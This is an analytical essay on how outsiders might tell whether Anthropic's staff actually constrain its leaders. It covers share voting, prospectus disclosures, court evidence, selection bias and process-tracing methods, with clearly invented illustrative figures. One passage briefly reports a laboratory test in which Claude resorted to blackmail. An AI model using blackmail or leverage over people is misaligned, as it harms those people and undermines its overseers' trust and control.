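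Such a vote could let staff constrain the founders. Suppose the trustees plan to replace a director because he keeps approving risky releases, and the founders need the employees' votes to stop them. If the employees refuse, the founders lose, and the recorded vote would show that staff had constrained them. But employees could also side with the founders, perhaps because a cautious board would hurt the share price, and so help remove a check on the leadership.

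Nothing in thezvi's summary suggests that employees could use these votes to start such a fight without the founders, or to delay a model.

If votes are proportional to pledged shares, a few people could decide the result. In an invented company where 200 early employees have each pledged 500,000 shares and the other 5,100 have pledged an average of 2,000, the first group would have 100 million votes and the second about 10 million. Fewer than 4% of the staff would control 91% of the vote. Nolan reported that Anthropic's early employees came largely from the AI safety community. A Class E majority might therefore care more about catastrophic risk than a majority of the company's 5,300 employees would. It might also be closer to the founders, who hired many of these early employees and have also made charitable pledges.

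Rijo reports that employees who go to work for a competitor lose this stock. A researcher who resigned in protest and joined OpenAI would lose her vote on Anthropic's governance, but no money. Rijo also found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds irrevocable proxies over the shares of two charities, meaning that he casts their votes. Shares that go to charity can therefore increase his influence.

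The employees' votes may not last as long as the trust. On thezvi's reading, employees would lose their votes when Class F ends. Under the timetable Libnanews reported, that could happen about 18 months after the number of eligible founders falls below three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the trust's share has no expiry date. The Standard reports that once Class F is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders can't replace all the directors at once. Employees would then have no special vote, and the company's leaders might not share the founders' beliefs.

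Outsiders would probably learn the result of any Class E vote. US securities rules require a listed company to report how many votes stockholders cast for and against each matter, usually within four business days of the meeting. If Anthropic reported Class E separately, the public would have its first reliable count of employees who opposed the founders on a particular matter. But the founders can avoid such a count by not calling a vote they expect to lose. If years passed without a Class E vote, outsiders couldn't tell from that alone whether the founders feared losing one or never disagreed with the trust.

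### What Anthropic told investors about its staff

A company that makes a materially false statement in a prospectus may have to compensate the people who bought its shares. This makes a prospectus more trustworthy than a recruitment page on facts such as how many people the company employs. It also leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so that investors can't later complain that one was left out.

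Anthropic's warning about its culture belongs to this second kind. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the S-1, Anthropic told investors that competitive pressure, the departure of senior executives or very fast growth could draw it away from its mission and so damage the culture it credits for much of its success. The founders also presented their devotion to the mission as an advantage in recruiting.

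The warning doesn't show that the leaders have ever changed a decision to protect that culture. The newmoney summary also mentions only departures of senior executives, so it doesn't show how much the company would fear losing a group of ordinary researchers.

The draft S-1 that Reuters saw, as The Straits Times reported, describes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which capability and safety reinforce each other. That description would not reflect the view of an employee who thought the two were in conflict. thezvi thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. A company has little reason to tell investors that employees forced its chief executive to give up revenue, so outsiders can infer little from the absence of such an account in the S-1.

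NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes a warning that Anthropic's public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. If the company later delays a profitable model, its leaders can point to this warning, which predates any particular dispute. The delay would fit beliefs shared by leaders and staff at least as well as it would fit pressure from staff.

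Now that Anthropic is listed, it must promptly file a public report if an executive knows that a director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. The report must describe the disagreement and include any letter the director wrote about it. When a senior executive such as the chief financial officer leaves, the company has to report the departure but not the reason. The rule doesn't cover researchers or team leaders. But if a director resigned because the board had ignored a staff warning, the public could learn of the warning from the director's letter.

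### Evaluators who work inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work within the company. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals. thezvi read the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic will admit them, but that any deliberate slowing of AI development would have to be industry-wide.

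METR reviewed the Opus 4 report months after the model's release. An evaluator already working in Anthropic's offices could find out what staff want before the leaders decide. For example, a test team might tell her on Monday that it wants two more months. On Wednesday an executive might tell her that the company intends to release the model on schedule, and on Friday the leaders might announce a delay. Her notes would then contain dated evidence of what each side wanted, which no system card or leaked memo has given outsiders.

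Amodei's promise of access doesn't guarantee any of this. The agreement would have to let an evaluator interview staff without their managers present and see the feedback that goes to the board. An evaluator Anthropic hired only to test its models might never ask who had objected to a release, since her job wouldn't require it.

An outside evaluator would also have to be able to publish her findings. Companies usually want to check an evaluator's report for trade secrets, which is fair, but a right to remove all confidential information would probably let them cut what a team recommended and how the chief executive replied. Even an evaluator who can publish freely may soften her criticism if the company can end her access or replace her next year. Giving evaluators fixed terms, and having an outside body appoint and pay them, would reduce that problem.

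Leaders who know that an embedded evaluator is watching may delay a model because they fear her report. If staff wanted the same delay, outsiders might credit them instead. Her notes would help only if they showed what the leaders had planned before learning of her concerns.

### What courts can bring out

A court can compel people to hand over messages and answer questions under oath, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its leaders over the company's move away from its origins as a charity. His lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, in October 2025, and the transcript became public soon afterwards.

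Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of the directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. OpenAI had not published any of this in the two years since the firing.

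The lawyers also asked Sutskever how he had expected employees to react. He said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

Outsiders can almost never observe how leaders expect their staff to react. Sutskever's testimony suggests that fear of the staff did not restrain OpenAI's board when it fired Altman, because at least one director had badly misjudged how they would respond. The employees affected the outcome only after the firing, through open pressure. Someone who knew only that the employees were powerful might have guessed that the directors had taken that power into account.

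The testimony has weaknesses. Sutskever was describing events from almost two years earlier, after he had publicly regretted his part in them and left to start a rival company. Musk's lawyers chose the questions to help Musk's case, which was about OpenAI's charitable status, not how its staff influenced decisions.

Court filings have also revealed things Anthropic had kept private. Authors sued it for copying their books, and filings made public in January 2026 included an internal planning document about Project Panama, an effort to buy books in bulk, cut them up and scan them. The document's writer noted that the company did not want people to know it was working on this. The case concerned copyright, so the lawyers had little reason to ask whether any employee had objected.

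A lawsuit about safety decisions would be more informative, and Anthropic's own employees might be able to bring one. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public interest if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A few employees with valuable shareholdings could easily meet that requirement. They would probably lose, because the law protects directors who were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved their decision. But if a judge let the case proceed far enough, the directors might have to produce the staff feedback they had received and explain under oath what they did with it.

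## Why the reported episodes are not a fair sample

Counting how often staff got their way in known disputes with Anthropic's leaders would mislead outsiders if the disputes staff win are more or less likely to become public than the ones they lose.

This problem is called selection bias. In one common form, survivorship bias, the cases that failed drop out of sight. Someone who judges the restaurant business by visiting restaurants will think it is easier than it is, because the failed ones have closed. The reported episodes similarly leave out plans that Anthropic's leaders dropped before anyone outside heard of them, and stopping some of those plans may have been the staff's biggest success.

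### The Claude model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint happened in 2022. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic published this account on 8 March 2023, the same month it launched Claude. It said it was now willing to release the model because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

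*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, described the delay as Dario Amodei's personal decision. Amodei feared that a release would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept the model in internal testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and reported that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. Amodei told him the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

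Amodei told the story again on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said that waiting had probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He also called the decision "well documented".

The three accounts are compatible, but they all come largely from Anthropic's own people; Perrigo, for example, interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees. None of them covers what the rest of the staff wanted. Amodei may have given way to employees who wanted to wait, overruled employees who wanted to launch, or agreed with nearly everyone at a company of about 50 people. All three accounts describe the same episode, so an outsider who counted them separately would overstate the evidence, and that episode may not have been contested.

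There is little serious doubt that the delay happened, and two readers who commented on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* both accepted that it did. One gave Anthropic credit for holding back a model that could have attracted a lot of investment. The other believed that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration. If so, the delay may have done little to prevent a race.

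Most outsiders learned of the delay because Anthropic told them, at least six months after the decision, when it had a product to launch. If researchers had urged Amodei to hold the model back and he had released it anyway, the public would have seen an ordinary product launch, and Anthropic would have had no reason to mention the argument.

### Who reports what

Anthropic gains from stories of restraint. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet is that "a safer technology makes more money". Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic told investors much the same. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group that often criticises AI companies, is harsher in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition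 in sector*, where she describes a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself.

True stories can still form a biased sample if similar stories with different outcomes go untold. In the podcast transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), the interviewer raised the criticism that Anthropic publicises the dangers of AI to get attention. Mann, a technical lead for product engineering at the company, replied that it had built a prototype consumer app that let Claude operate a person's computer, but had offered the feature only to developers because it couldn't make the app safe enough. This is a reasonable answer, but if a colleague had argued against giving developers the feature too, and had lost, Mann would have had no reason to mention it.

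Anthropic publishes some embarrassing results about its models, and this candour can make its leaders look responsible. Mann mentioned a laboratory test in which Claude resorted to blackmail, and said that policymakers trust the company more because it doesn't hide such results. An admission that staff had to force the leaders to be careful would instead make them look irresponsible.

What Anthropic reports also depends on its audience. Perrigo's profile opens with Amodei giving up fame and fortune for safety, whereas thezvi thought the S-1 played down Anthropic's willingness to make such sacrifices. Securities law affects how much the company reports, too. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts that Anthropic declined to answer a columnist's questions about the prospectus, citing rules that limit what companies can say before a listing. If outsiders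 heard of fewer concessions to staff that autumn, those rules could be the reason.

Former employees who criticise Anthropic are more likely to describe arguments they lost than ones they won, because the losses help explain why they left. But Jacob Coxon, for example, criticised the company's whole strategy rather than a particular decision.

Journalists look for conflict, so they are more likely to report a dispute that ends in a resignation, which gives them a name, a date and perhaps a letter to quote, than one that a manager settles by adding two weeks of testing. They also depend on whoever will talk to them, so their articles partly reflect which episodes the company and its critics choose to discuss.

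The people who know about quiet concessions have the least reason to mention them. Leaders who gave way may not want to encourage more objections, and staff who won may not want to embarrass leaders they will need to persuade again. If a concession causes a delay that becomes public, the company can present it as the leaders' own caution, and outsiders will probably record it as agreement between leaders and staff. If leaders dropped a plan because they expected objections, there may be no dispute to report.

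The company's stories probably make leaders look more cautious than they are, while critics' stories probably understate how much influence staff have. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which effect is larger.

### What uneven reporting does to the numbers

Let *p* be the true share of contested decisions that staff changed. The reporting rate is the probability that an episode becomes publicly known. Call it *r1* for decisions that staff changed and *r0* for those they didn't. Among the known episodes, the share that staff changed will on average be about

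*r1*·*p* / (*r1*·*p* + *r0*·(1 − *p*)).

In an invented company with 1,000 contested decisions, staff changed 300, so *p* is 0.3.

| Reporting rates | Known, staff changed it | Known, staff did not | Share that outsiders see as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r1* = 0.05, *r0* = 0.20 | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| *r1* = 0.20, *r0* = 0.05 | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| *r1* = 0.05, *r0* = 0.05 | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The decisions are the same in every row, but an outsider would think from the first row that staff usually lost and from the second that they usually won. In the last row, outsiders hear of only one decision in 20 but still get the right answer, because wins and losses are equally likely to become public.

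Collecting more stories would make outsiders more confident in their estimate without correcting its bias. If the company made ten times as many decisions and the first row's reporting rates still applied, outsiders would know of 1,550 episodes instead of 155, and staff would still appear to have changed 10% of them.

Anyone who knows how the two rates compare can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the true share from the reported one. Suppose outsiders know of eight contested decisions and staff changed three of them, or 37.5%. If cases that leaders won are four times as likely to surface as cases that staff changed, the true share is about 71%. If the ratio is reversed, the true share is about 13%. These figures are illustrative, and outsiders can't tell from the eight cases alone which ratio is right.

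### The range that the known cases allow

In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), the economist Charles Manski describes a method that doesn't require guessing the reporting rates. He starts with what the data show without any assumptions about the missing cases, then works out how much each added assumption narrows the answer. For a yes-or-no outcome, the share of "yes" cases is lowest if every missing case was a "no" and highest if every one was a "yes". *Partial Identification*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this with houses that never go on the market. If they had, perhaps none would have sold, or perhaps all of them would.

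Suppose, again with invented figures, that Anthropic has made 50 contested decisions. Outsiders know the outcomes of eight, and staff changed three of those. If staff changed none of the other 42, they changed 3 out of 50 overall, or 6%. If they changed all 42, the total is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

The bounds are 84 percentage points apart because outsiders don't know the outcomes of 84% of the decisions. Learning 30 more outcomes would shrink the gap to 24 points, whatever those outcomes were.

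An outsider can get a single figure by assuming that the missing decisions resemble the known ones, so that staff changed 37.5% of all 50. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski shows that the data can never refute it, because they contain nothing about the missing outcomes. He uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the general principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

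Weaker assumptions narrow the range but don't give a single figure. Someone who thinks Anthropic advertises its concessions might assume that staff changed the hidden decisions no more often than the known ones, which would put the true share between 6% and 37.5%. Someone who thinks most concessions are quiet might assume that staff changed the hidden decisions at least as often, which would put it between 37.5% and 90%. Both assumptions are plausible, so people may agree on every known fact and still disagree about staff influence because they differ about the episodes they can't see.

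Even the range from 6% to 90% holds only if outsiders understood the known cases correctly. If leaders wanted all three supposed concessions anyway, staff changed none of the known decisions and the lower bound falls to zero. It would be easy to mistake the 2022 delay for a concession.

### Why nobody knows how many decisions were contested

The total of 50 contested decisions in the last example was invented, and no outsider could replace it with a real one. With the same eight known cases, a total of 20 would put the true share between 15% and 75%, and a total of 500 would put it between 0.6% and 99%.

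The sample depends partly on what counts as one decision. When Anthropic releases a model, its leaders also decide how long to test it, which safeguards to add, who gets access first and what the system card will contain. Staff might win on the safeguards and lose on the release date. That could count as one contested decision or several, and someone who wanted to show that staff often win could choose whichever count supported that claim.

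Some changes happen without a decision. If staff disliked the gradual drift towards pushing the frontier that Shaya Zarkesh described, for example, they may never have had a meeting at which to oppose it.

Before calling a decision contested, outsiders would also have to know what leadership and employees each wanted, including employees who kept quiet. They would have to agree on how many objectors make a substantial group, because 20 people could be most of the experts on a question and still be less than half a percent of the company.

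Plans that leaders abandoned early make the share even harder to estimate. Suppose that, besides the 50 contested decisions, leaders gave up 20 plans because they feared how staff would react. Staff changed the outcome in all 20, so the true share would lie between 33% and 93%. The lower bound rises from 6% to 33% because the added cases all ended the same way, although outsiders have learned nothing more about the original 50. Outsiders also could not show how many such plans there were, or whether there were any.

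### Ways to get a better sample

Manski points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that better data can ease the choice between strong conclusions and credible ones. Three approaches could help outsiders here, although none removes the bias completely.

#### Starting from a list of decisions

Researchers could start with a list of decisions instead of the reported episodes. They might include every major model release, every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy and every large government contract since 2023, then look for evidence of what staff and leaders wanted for each one. They would have to mark many entries "unknown", which would show how little the famous episodes cover.

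Better still, researchers could add disputes to the list before anyone knows how they will end. If a reporter learns in March that a safety team opposes a release planned for May, researchers could record the dispute at once and follow it until leaders decide. The outcome then couldn't affect whether they include it.

A list like this can contain only decisions that outsiders have heard of. In October 2022 it would have left out Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, because the public didn't know the model existed. Many of the decisions that staff influenced most may be missing for the same reason.

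#### Asking every former employee

Researchers could also contact everyone who has left Anthropic, rather than only those who come forward, and ask them all the same questions. The questions should leave room for both complaints and praise. A good one might be "What were the last three company decisions that your team disagreed with, and what happened to each?" The answers would include staff victories that nobody had thought worth telling a journalist about.

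Many people would not reply to researchers, some because of confidentiality agreements. Suppose researchers write to 200 former employees and 80 answer, of whom 20 describe a decision that staff changed. Manski's bounds put the share of all 200 who could describe one anywhere between 10% and 70%, even if every answer is accurate. Raising the response rate would narrow that range more than writing to more people would.

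Surveys also tend to miss disputes that few people knew about. If each witness has a 30% chance of answering, independently of the others, a dispute with 20 witnesses is almost certain to be reported, but one with two witnesses has only a 51% chance. A quiet concession between a team leader and the chief executive may have only two witnesses, and both may still work at Anthropic. People who left may also have lost more arguments than those who stayed, so even a complete survey of former employees could understate how often staff win.

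#### Modelling the selection

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) presents a statistical correction for samples whose members select themselves. It treats the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of an equation, and applies the method to women's work. Researchers can observe wages only for women who have jobs. If women who could earn more are more likely to take jobs, the average wage of working women overstates what the others would earn.

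In Heckman's method, researchers first estimate how likely each woman is to work, using data on those who do and those who don't. They then use this estimate to calculate a correction term, which they add to the wage equation. The term accounts for unmeasured qualities that affect both whether a woman works and how much she is paid.

To make this correction convincingly, researchers need a variable that affects whether a woman works but does not directly affect the wage she could earn. They have often used the number of young children she has. Without such a variable, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about how the statistical errors are distributed, which researchers can barely test with the data.

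For Anthropic, researchers would need something that changes whether a dispute becomes public but not how it ends. The quiet period before the listing may not meet both conditions. Legal rules reduced what the company said, but the listing could also have changed how disputes ended, because leaders about to sell shares might have been less willing to delay a profitable model or more afraid of a public row with their staff.

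Unrelated news might work better. If an election or a war fills the newspapers in the week of a dispute, reporters may never cover the dispute, but the leaders' decision should be much the same. Leaders could undermine this by saving unpopular decisions for busy news weeks, and a dispute that reporters missed might still come out a year later when somebody resigns.

The method also requires information about disputes that never became public, because its first step compares reported cases with unreported ones. Researchers would need a good list of contested decisions before they could start. With only eight known outcomes, any correction they estimated would also be very imprecise.

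## Signals that separate constraint from decisions leaders would have made anyway

Outsiders know of too few contested decisions at Anthropic to estimate how often staff win, but they could still examine one decision closely. Political scientists call this process tracing. They list the rival explanations of an event, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method partly through a Sherlock Holmes story.

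### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by whether it must exist if an explanation is true and whether it could exist if the explanation is false. The combinations of answers give four tests. If Anthropic delayed a model by two months, outsiders could use these tests to judge whether staff had forced its leaders to do so.

A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Staff can't have forced the delay unless leaders knew of their objections, or expected them, before deciding. If the leaders set the new date in March and neither knew of nor expected any objection until April, the explanation fails. Passing the test proves little, because leaders can know about an objection and ignore it.

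A *smoking gun* is evidence that outsiders would hardly ever find unless staff had constrained the decision, such as a private message in which the chief executive writes that he still wants to release on Monday but won't because the safety team would resign. Such a message would nearly settle the matter, but failing to find one would barely weaken the case for constraint, since leaders seldom write such things down.

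*Straw in the wind* fits one explanation slightly better than another, as employees' posts welcoming the delay would.

A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Complete and honest minutes of the meeting where leaders changed the date might do this, because they would record whether the reason was the threatened resignations or a customer's demand.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same evidence can fit different categories depending on what else a researcher knows. If the chief executive had posted his message in a channel that thousands of employees read, he might have been flattering them, and the message would no longer be a smoking gun.

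### How surprising the evidence would be

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that researchers don't need the four categories, because evidence differs in strength by degree. They recommend imagining that each explanation is true in turn and asking how surprising the evidence would then be. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if staff constrained the decision, divided by its probability if they did not. Bayes' rule then gives

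odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 25% probability that staff constrained a decision. Staff protest, and leaders then do what they asked. The outsider gives this sequence an 80% probability if staff constrained the leaders and 60% if they didn't, since leaders who had already planned a delay might also announce it after a protest. The first probability is 1.33 times the second, so the odds that staff constrained the decision rise from 1:3 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%.

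Then somebody leaks a memo, written before the protest, in which a leader argued against the delay. The outsider gives the appearance of such a memo a probability of 0.4 if staff constrained the decision and 0.1 if they didn't. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of 4 makes them 16 to 9, which raises the probability to 64%. The order of the evidence makes no difference, so an outsider who had seen the memo first would have gone from 25% to 57% and then to 64%.

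All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often Anthropic's leaders write such memos.

Even the memo is fairly weak evidence by the standards of Fairfield and Charman. They measure evidence in decibels, where a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, which is about where they would call evidence decisive. The memo provides 6 decibels. The concession provides a little over 1, about the smallest change in belief that the statistician I. J. Good thought people could reliably judge.

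"Staff did not constrain the decision" also covers several different stories. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove at the scene of the crime. It is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. They therefore advise comparing specific rivals, which the same invented figures allow:

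| Explanation | Before | Probability of the concession | Probability of the memo | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff constrained the leaders | 25% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 64% |
| The leaders wanted the delay all along | 60% | 0.6 | 0.025 | 7% |
| Persuasion or outside pressure changed the decision | 15% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 29% |

The memo makes it very unlikely that leaders and staff agreed from the start. It doesn't distinguish constraint from persuasion or a customer's demand, because a leader who later changed his mind for either of those reasons would have written the same memo. An outsider with such a memo would still need to find out what else happened between the memo and the decision.

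### Signals worth looking for

| Signal | What it would look like at Anthropic | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are on record wanting the opposite beforehand | A dated memo in which Dario Amodei argues for a release, a month before a delay | He may have been trying out an argument, or new test results may have changed his mind |
| The reversal costs money or position | Anthropic gives up a signed contract or lets a rival launch first | Leaders also pay for their own beliefs, and the decision may win customers or recruits |
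| The terms match a staff demand that no outsider made | A petition asks for 45 more days of testing on one risk, and leaders grant 45 days | Staff may have heard what leaders were about to offer and asked for that |
| Timing | Leaders drop a plan two days after 200 researchers object, with no other relevant news | Staff may speak up because they hear that leaders are already wavering |
| A witness with no reason to flatter staff gives them the credit | A frustrated customer complains that engineers blocked a deal | Executives may have blamed their staff to soften a refusal |
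| Rivals with different staff decide differently under the same pressure | Several companies receive the same government demand and only Anthropic refuses | The companies' leaders differ too |
| Caution changes as the make-up of the workforce changes | Testing periods shorten after many early researchers leave | Competition and investors' demands may have changed at the same time |

Evidence that leaders first opposed the outcome is probably the most useful of these signals, because at a company that hired for shared beliefs, the main rival explanation is that leaders already agreed with staff. That evidence can come from leaders' actions as well as their writing. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Google walked away from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal fight in 2018. Google had already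 taken the work on, so its leaders had presumably wanted it. Maven is therefore a better candidate for staff constraint than any decision where the leaders' starting position is unknown.

A decision that matches what staff asked for can be strong evidence of constraint if the request was specific enough. Suppose a petition asks for a 45-day delay. Leaders who gave way would grant exactly 45 days half the time, while leaders who had already planned some delay would choose 45 days one time in 20. A 45-day delay would then be 10 times as likely if leaders gave way. If the petition had asked only for "more testing", nearly any delay would match, so a match would be about equally likely in either case.

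A costly reversal is hard to interpret as a sign of staff constraint. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms early in 2026, it lost government business. But Fortune (2026) reported that its app became the most downloaded in the Apple and Android stores and that it had a record day for sign-ups. One investor expected a "net positive" for the company. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* described less supportive investors. To use the cost as a signal, an outsider would have to know what the leaders expected to lose when they decided. Even a heavy expected loss would show only that somebody cared a great deal about the outcome, and that person could have been Amodei himself.

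Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat testimony as evidence that a person said something, and to ask how likely the person would be to say it under each explanation. In their example, a president's adviser claims that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The adviser would say so if it were true, but he might say the same if the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislature. Likewise, an Anthropic executive who credits staff with changing a decision might do so whether or not they had changed it.

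Hostile witnesses don't have that motive, though they have others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" during the dispute, blaming the chief executive rather than the engineers. This is only weak evidence against staff constraint, because a negotiator may find it useful to make a quarrel personal and may know little about Anthropic's staff.

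### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic would have done with ordinary staff, but they can compare it with rivals. If companies with ordinary staff gave in to a demand that Anthropic resisted, Anthropic might also have given in with ordinary staff. The comparison works only if the companies faced the same pressure and their leaders wanted roughly the same things.

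The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it is to distinguish staff constraint from decisions leaders would have made anyway. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a US official claimed that one of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. A source also told Axios of "internal disquiet" among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, but this does not establish that staff caused the difference.

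The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a public letter supporting Anthropic's position. Staff opinion seems to have differed less between the companies than their decisions did, which suggests that the cause may lie with their leaders. But it is unclear how much the leaders' aims differed, because Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he would seek the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

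The letter doesn't rule out a difference in staff. Hundreds of signatures from two large companies could come from a small minority of their staff, and signing a letter is much easier than resigning. A fair comparison would require knowing what share of important researchers at each company were prepared to refuse the work.

The companies also affect one another. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI after its talks with Anthropic broke down, so Anthropic's refusal changed what OpenAI could gain by agreeing. There are too few frontier companies for outsiders to average out such effects. Outsiders would learn more by comparing the same companies over several decisions and checking whether the differences follow changes in staff or changes in leadership.

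Outsiders can also compare Anthropic's decisions before and after its workforce changes, much as Weingast and Moran did with the turnover of nearly a whole Senate subcommittee. The comparison works best when the workforce changes suddenly and little else does. Anthropic's growth took nearly two years, during which its competitors, revenue and plans for a stock market listing also changed. It would be much more informative if one safety team left in a single month and testing became laxer soon afterwards under the same executives. Even then, the team might have left because its members expected testing to become laxer.

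### Why debate, caution and praise reveal little

Much of the evidence people cite for staff influence would look almost the same without that influence. The lively arguments on Anthropic's Slack are close to a hoop test, meaning that their absence would count heavily against staff influence but their presence barely supports it. If an outsider had a 95% chance of hearing about such arguments when staff constrain leaders' decisions and an 85% chance when they don't, hearing about them would raise a 25% probability of constraint to 27%. Learning that nobody at Anthropic dared to argue would lower it to 10%, since staff who can't object can hardly put pressure on anyone.

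Cautious outcomes are weak evidence too, since founders who left OpenAI over safety would probably make some cautious decisions with any staff.

Leaders' praise of their staff is an even weaker signal, because it helps the company recruit. It is informative only when it is embarrassing, for example if Amodei described a specific plan of his that employees had stopped and that he still thought was right.

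Ten independent weak signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would together raise a probability of 25% to 46%. Ten stories about open debate at the same company, mostly from people who like working there, would raise it less because they are far from independent.

Missing evidence should be weighed the same way. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a British guide for evaluators, gives the example of someone feeling in a pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty of change, because the search would have found any. Outsiders can't search Anthropic that thoroughly. Suppose there is a 25% chance that staff constrained a decision, and a 5% chance that the public would hear about it if they did. Hearing nothing would lower the probability of constraint only to 24%. If an auditor who could read every message had a 90% chance of finding evidence of any constraint,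 finding none would lower the probability to 3%.

### Signals that repeat each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. Fairfield and Charman imagine a researcher who hears a story from an informant in December and then finds a similar story in a newspaper from the previous May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have got the story from the article. The interview therefore makes the article less surprising, so the article adds less confirmation.

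Suppose a second newspaper reports the leaked memo from the earlier calculation. An outsider who counted this as another ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 64% to 88%. If the second paper only rewrote the first paper's article, the correct ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 64%. If its reporters did a little checking of their own, the ratio might be 1.125, which gives 67%.

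Different kinds of signal can also share a cause. Suppose leaders reverse a plan two days after a petition and adopt its exact terms. If someone had told the petitioners in advance what leaders would announce, that leak would explain both the timing and the terms, so an outsider shouldn't count them as independent evidence of constraint.

The ratio also depends on how likely evidence is to reach outsiders. The memo's 0.4 might combine an 80% chance that a leader who gave way had written one with a 50% chance that it became public. Its 0.1 might combine a 20% chance that a leader who would have made the same decision anyway had written one with the same 50% chance that it became public. But if Anthropic more closely guarded memos from leaders who gave way, so that only 25% became public, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 and the final probability from 64% to 47%.

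### Why Anthropic removed its non-disparagement terms

The tests can be applied to Anthropic's 2024 decision to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. The decision has at least three possible explanations. Staff may have been uneasy about the terms, the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements may have alarmed the leaders, or the leaders may have concluded, as Sam McCandlish said, that the terms conflicted with the company's mission.

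The timing favours the scandal as the trigger. Anthropic had used such terms since at least mid-2022, roughly 24 months. If an unrelated staff complaint had prompted the removal, and was equally likely to do so in any month, the chance of the removal beginning in the month after the news about OpenAI was about 4%. If the scandal prompted it, the chance of it beginning within a month might have been 50%, which would make the timing about 12 times as likely. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says Anthropic backed off only after people criticised OpenAI.

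But leaders may have heard about the scandal from employees who read the news and asked whether Anthropic did the same thing. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether that happened or whether leaders read the story themselves and called their lawyers.

The other signals do little to show that staff constrained leaders. Leaders gave up little by removing the terms, so they might have done it without staff pressure. The clause's presence in a standard letter is weak evidence that they wanted it, because they may never have read it closely. According to an unconfirmed account, a departing employee asked for the clause to be removed and the request failed. If true, this would show that somebody in authority wanted it. Nanda negotiated other parts of his agreement in 2022 but not the secrecy. A current employee wrote on LessWrong that he or she would refuse to sign a secret agreement of this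 kind, but that was in July 2024, after the removal had begun.

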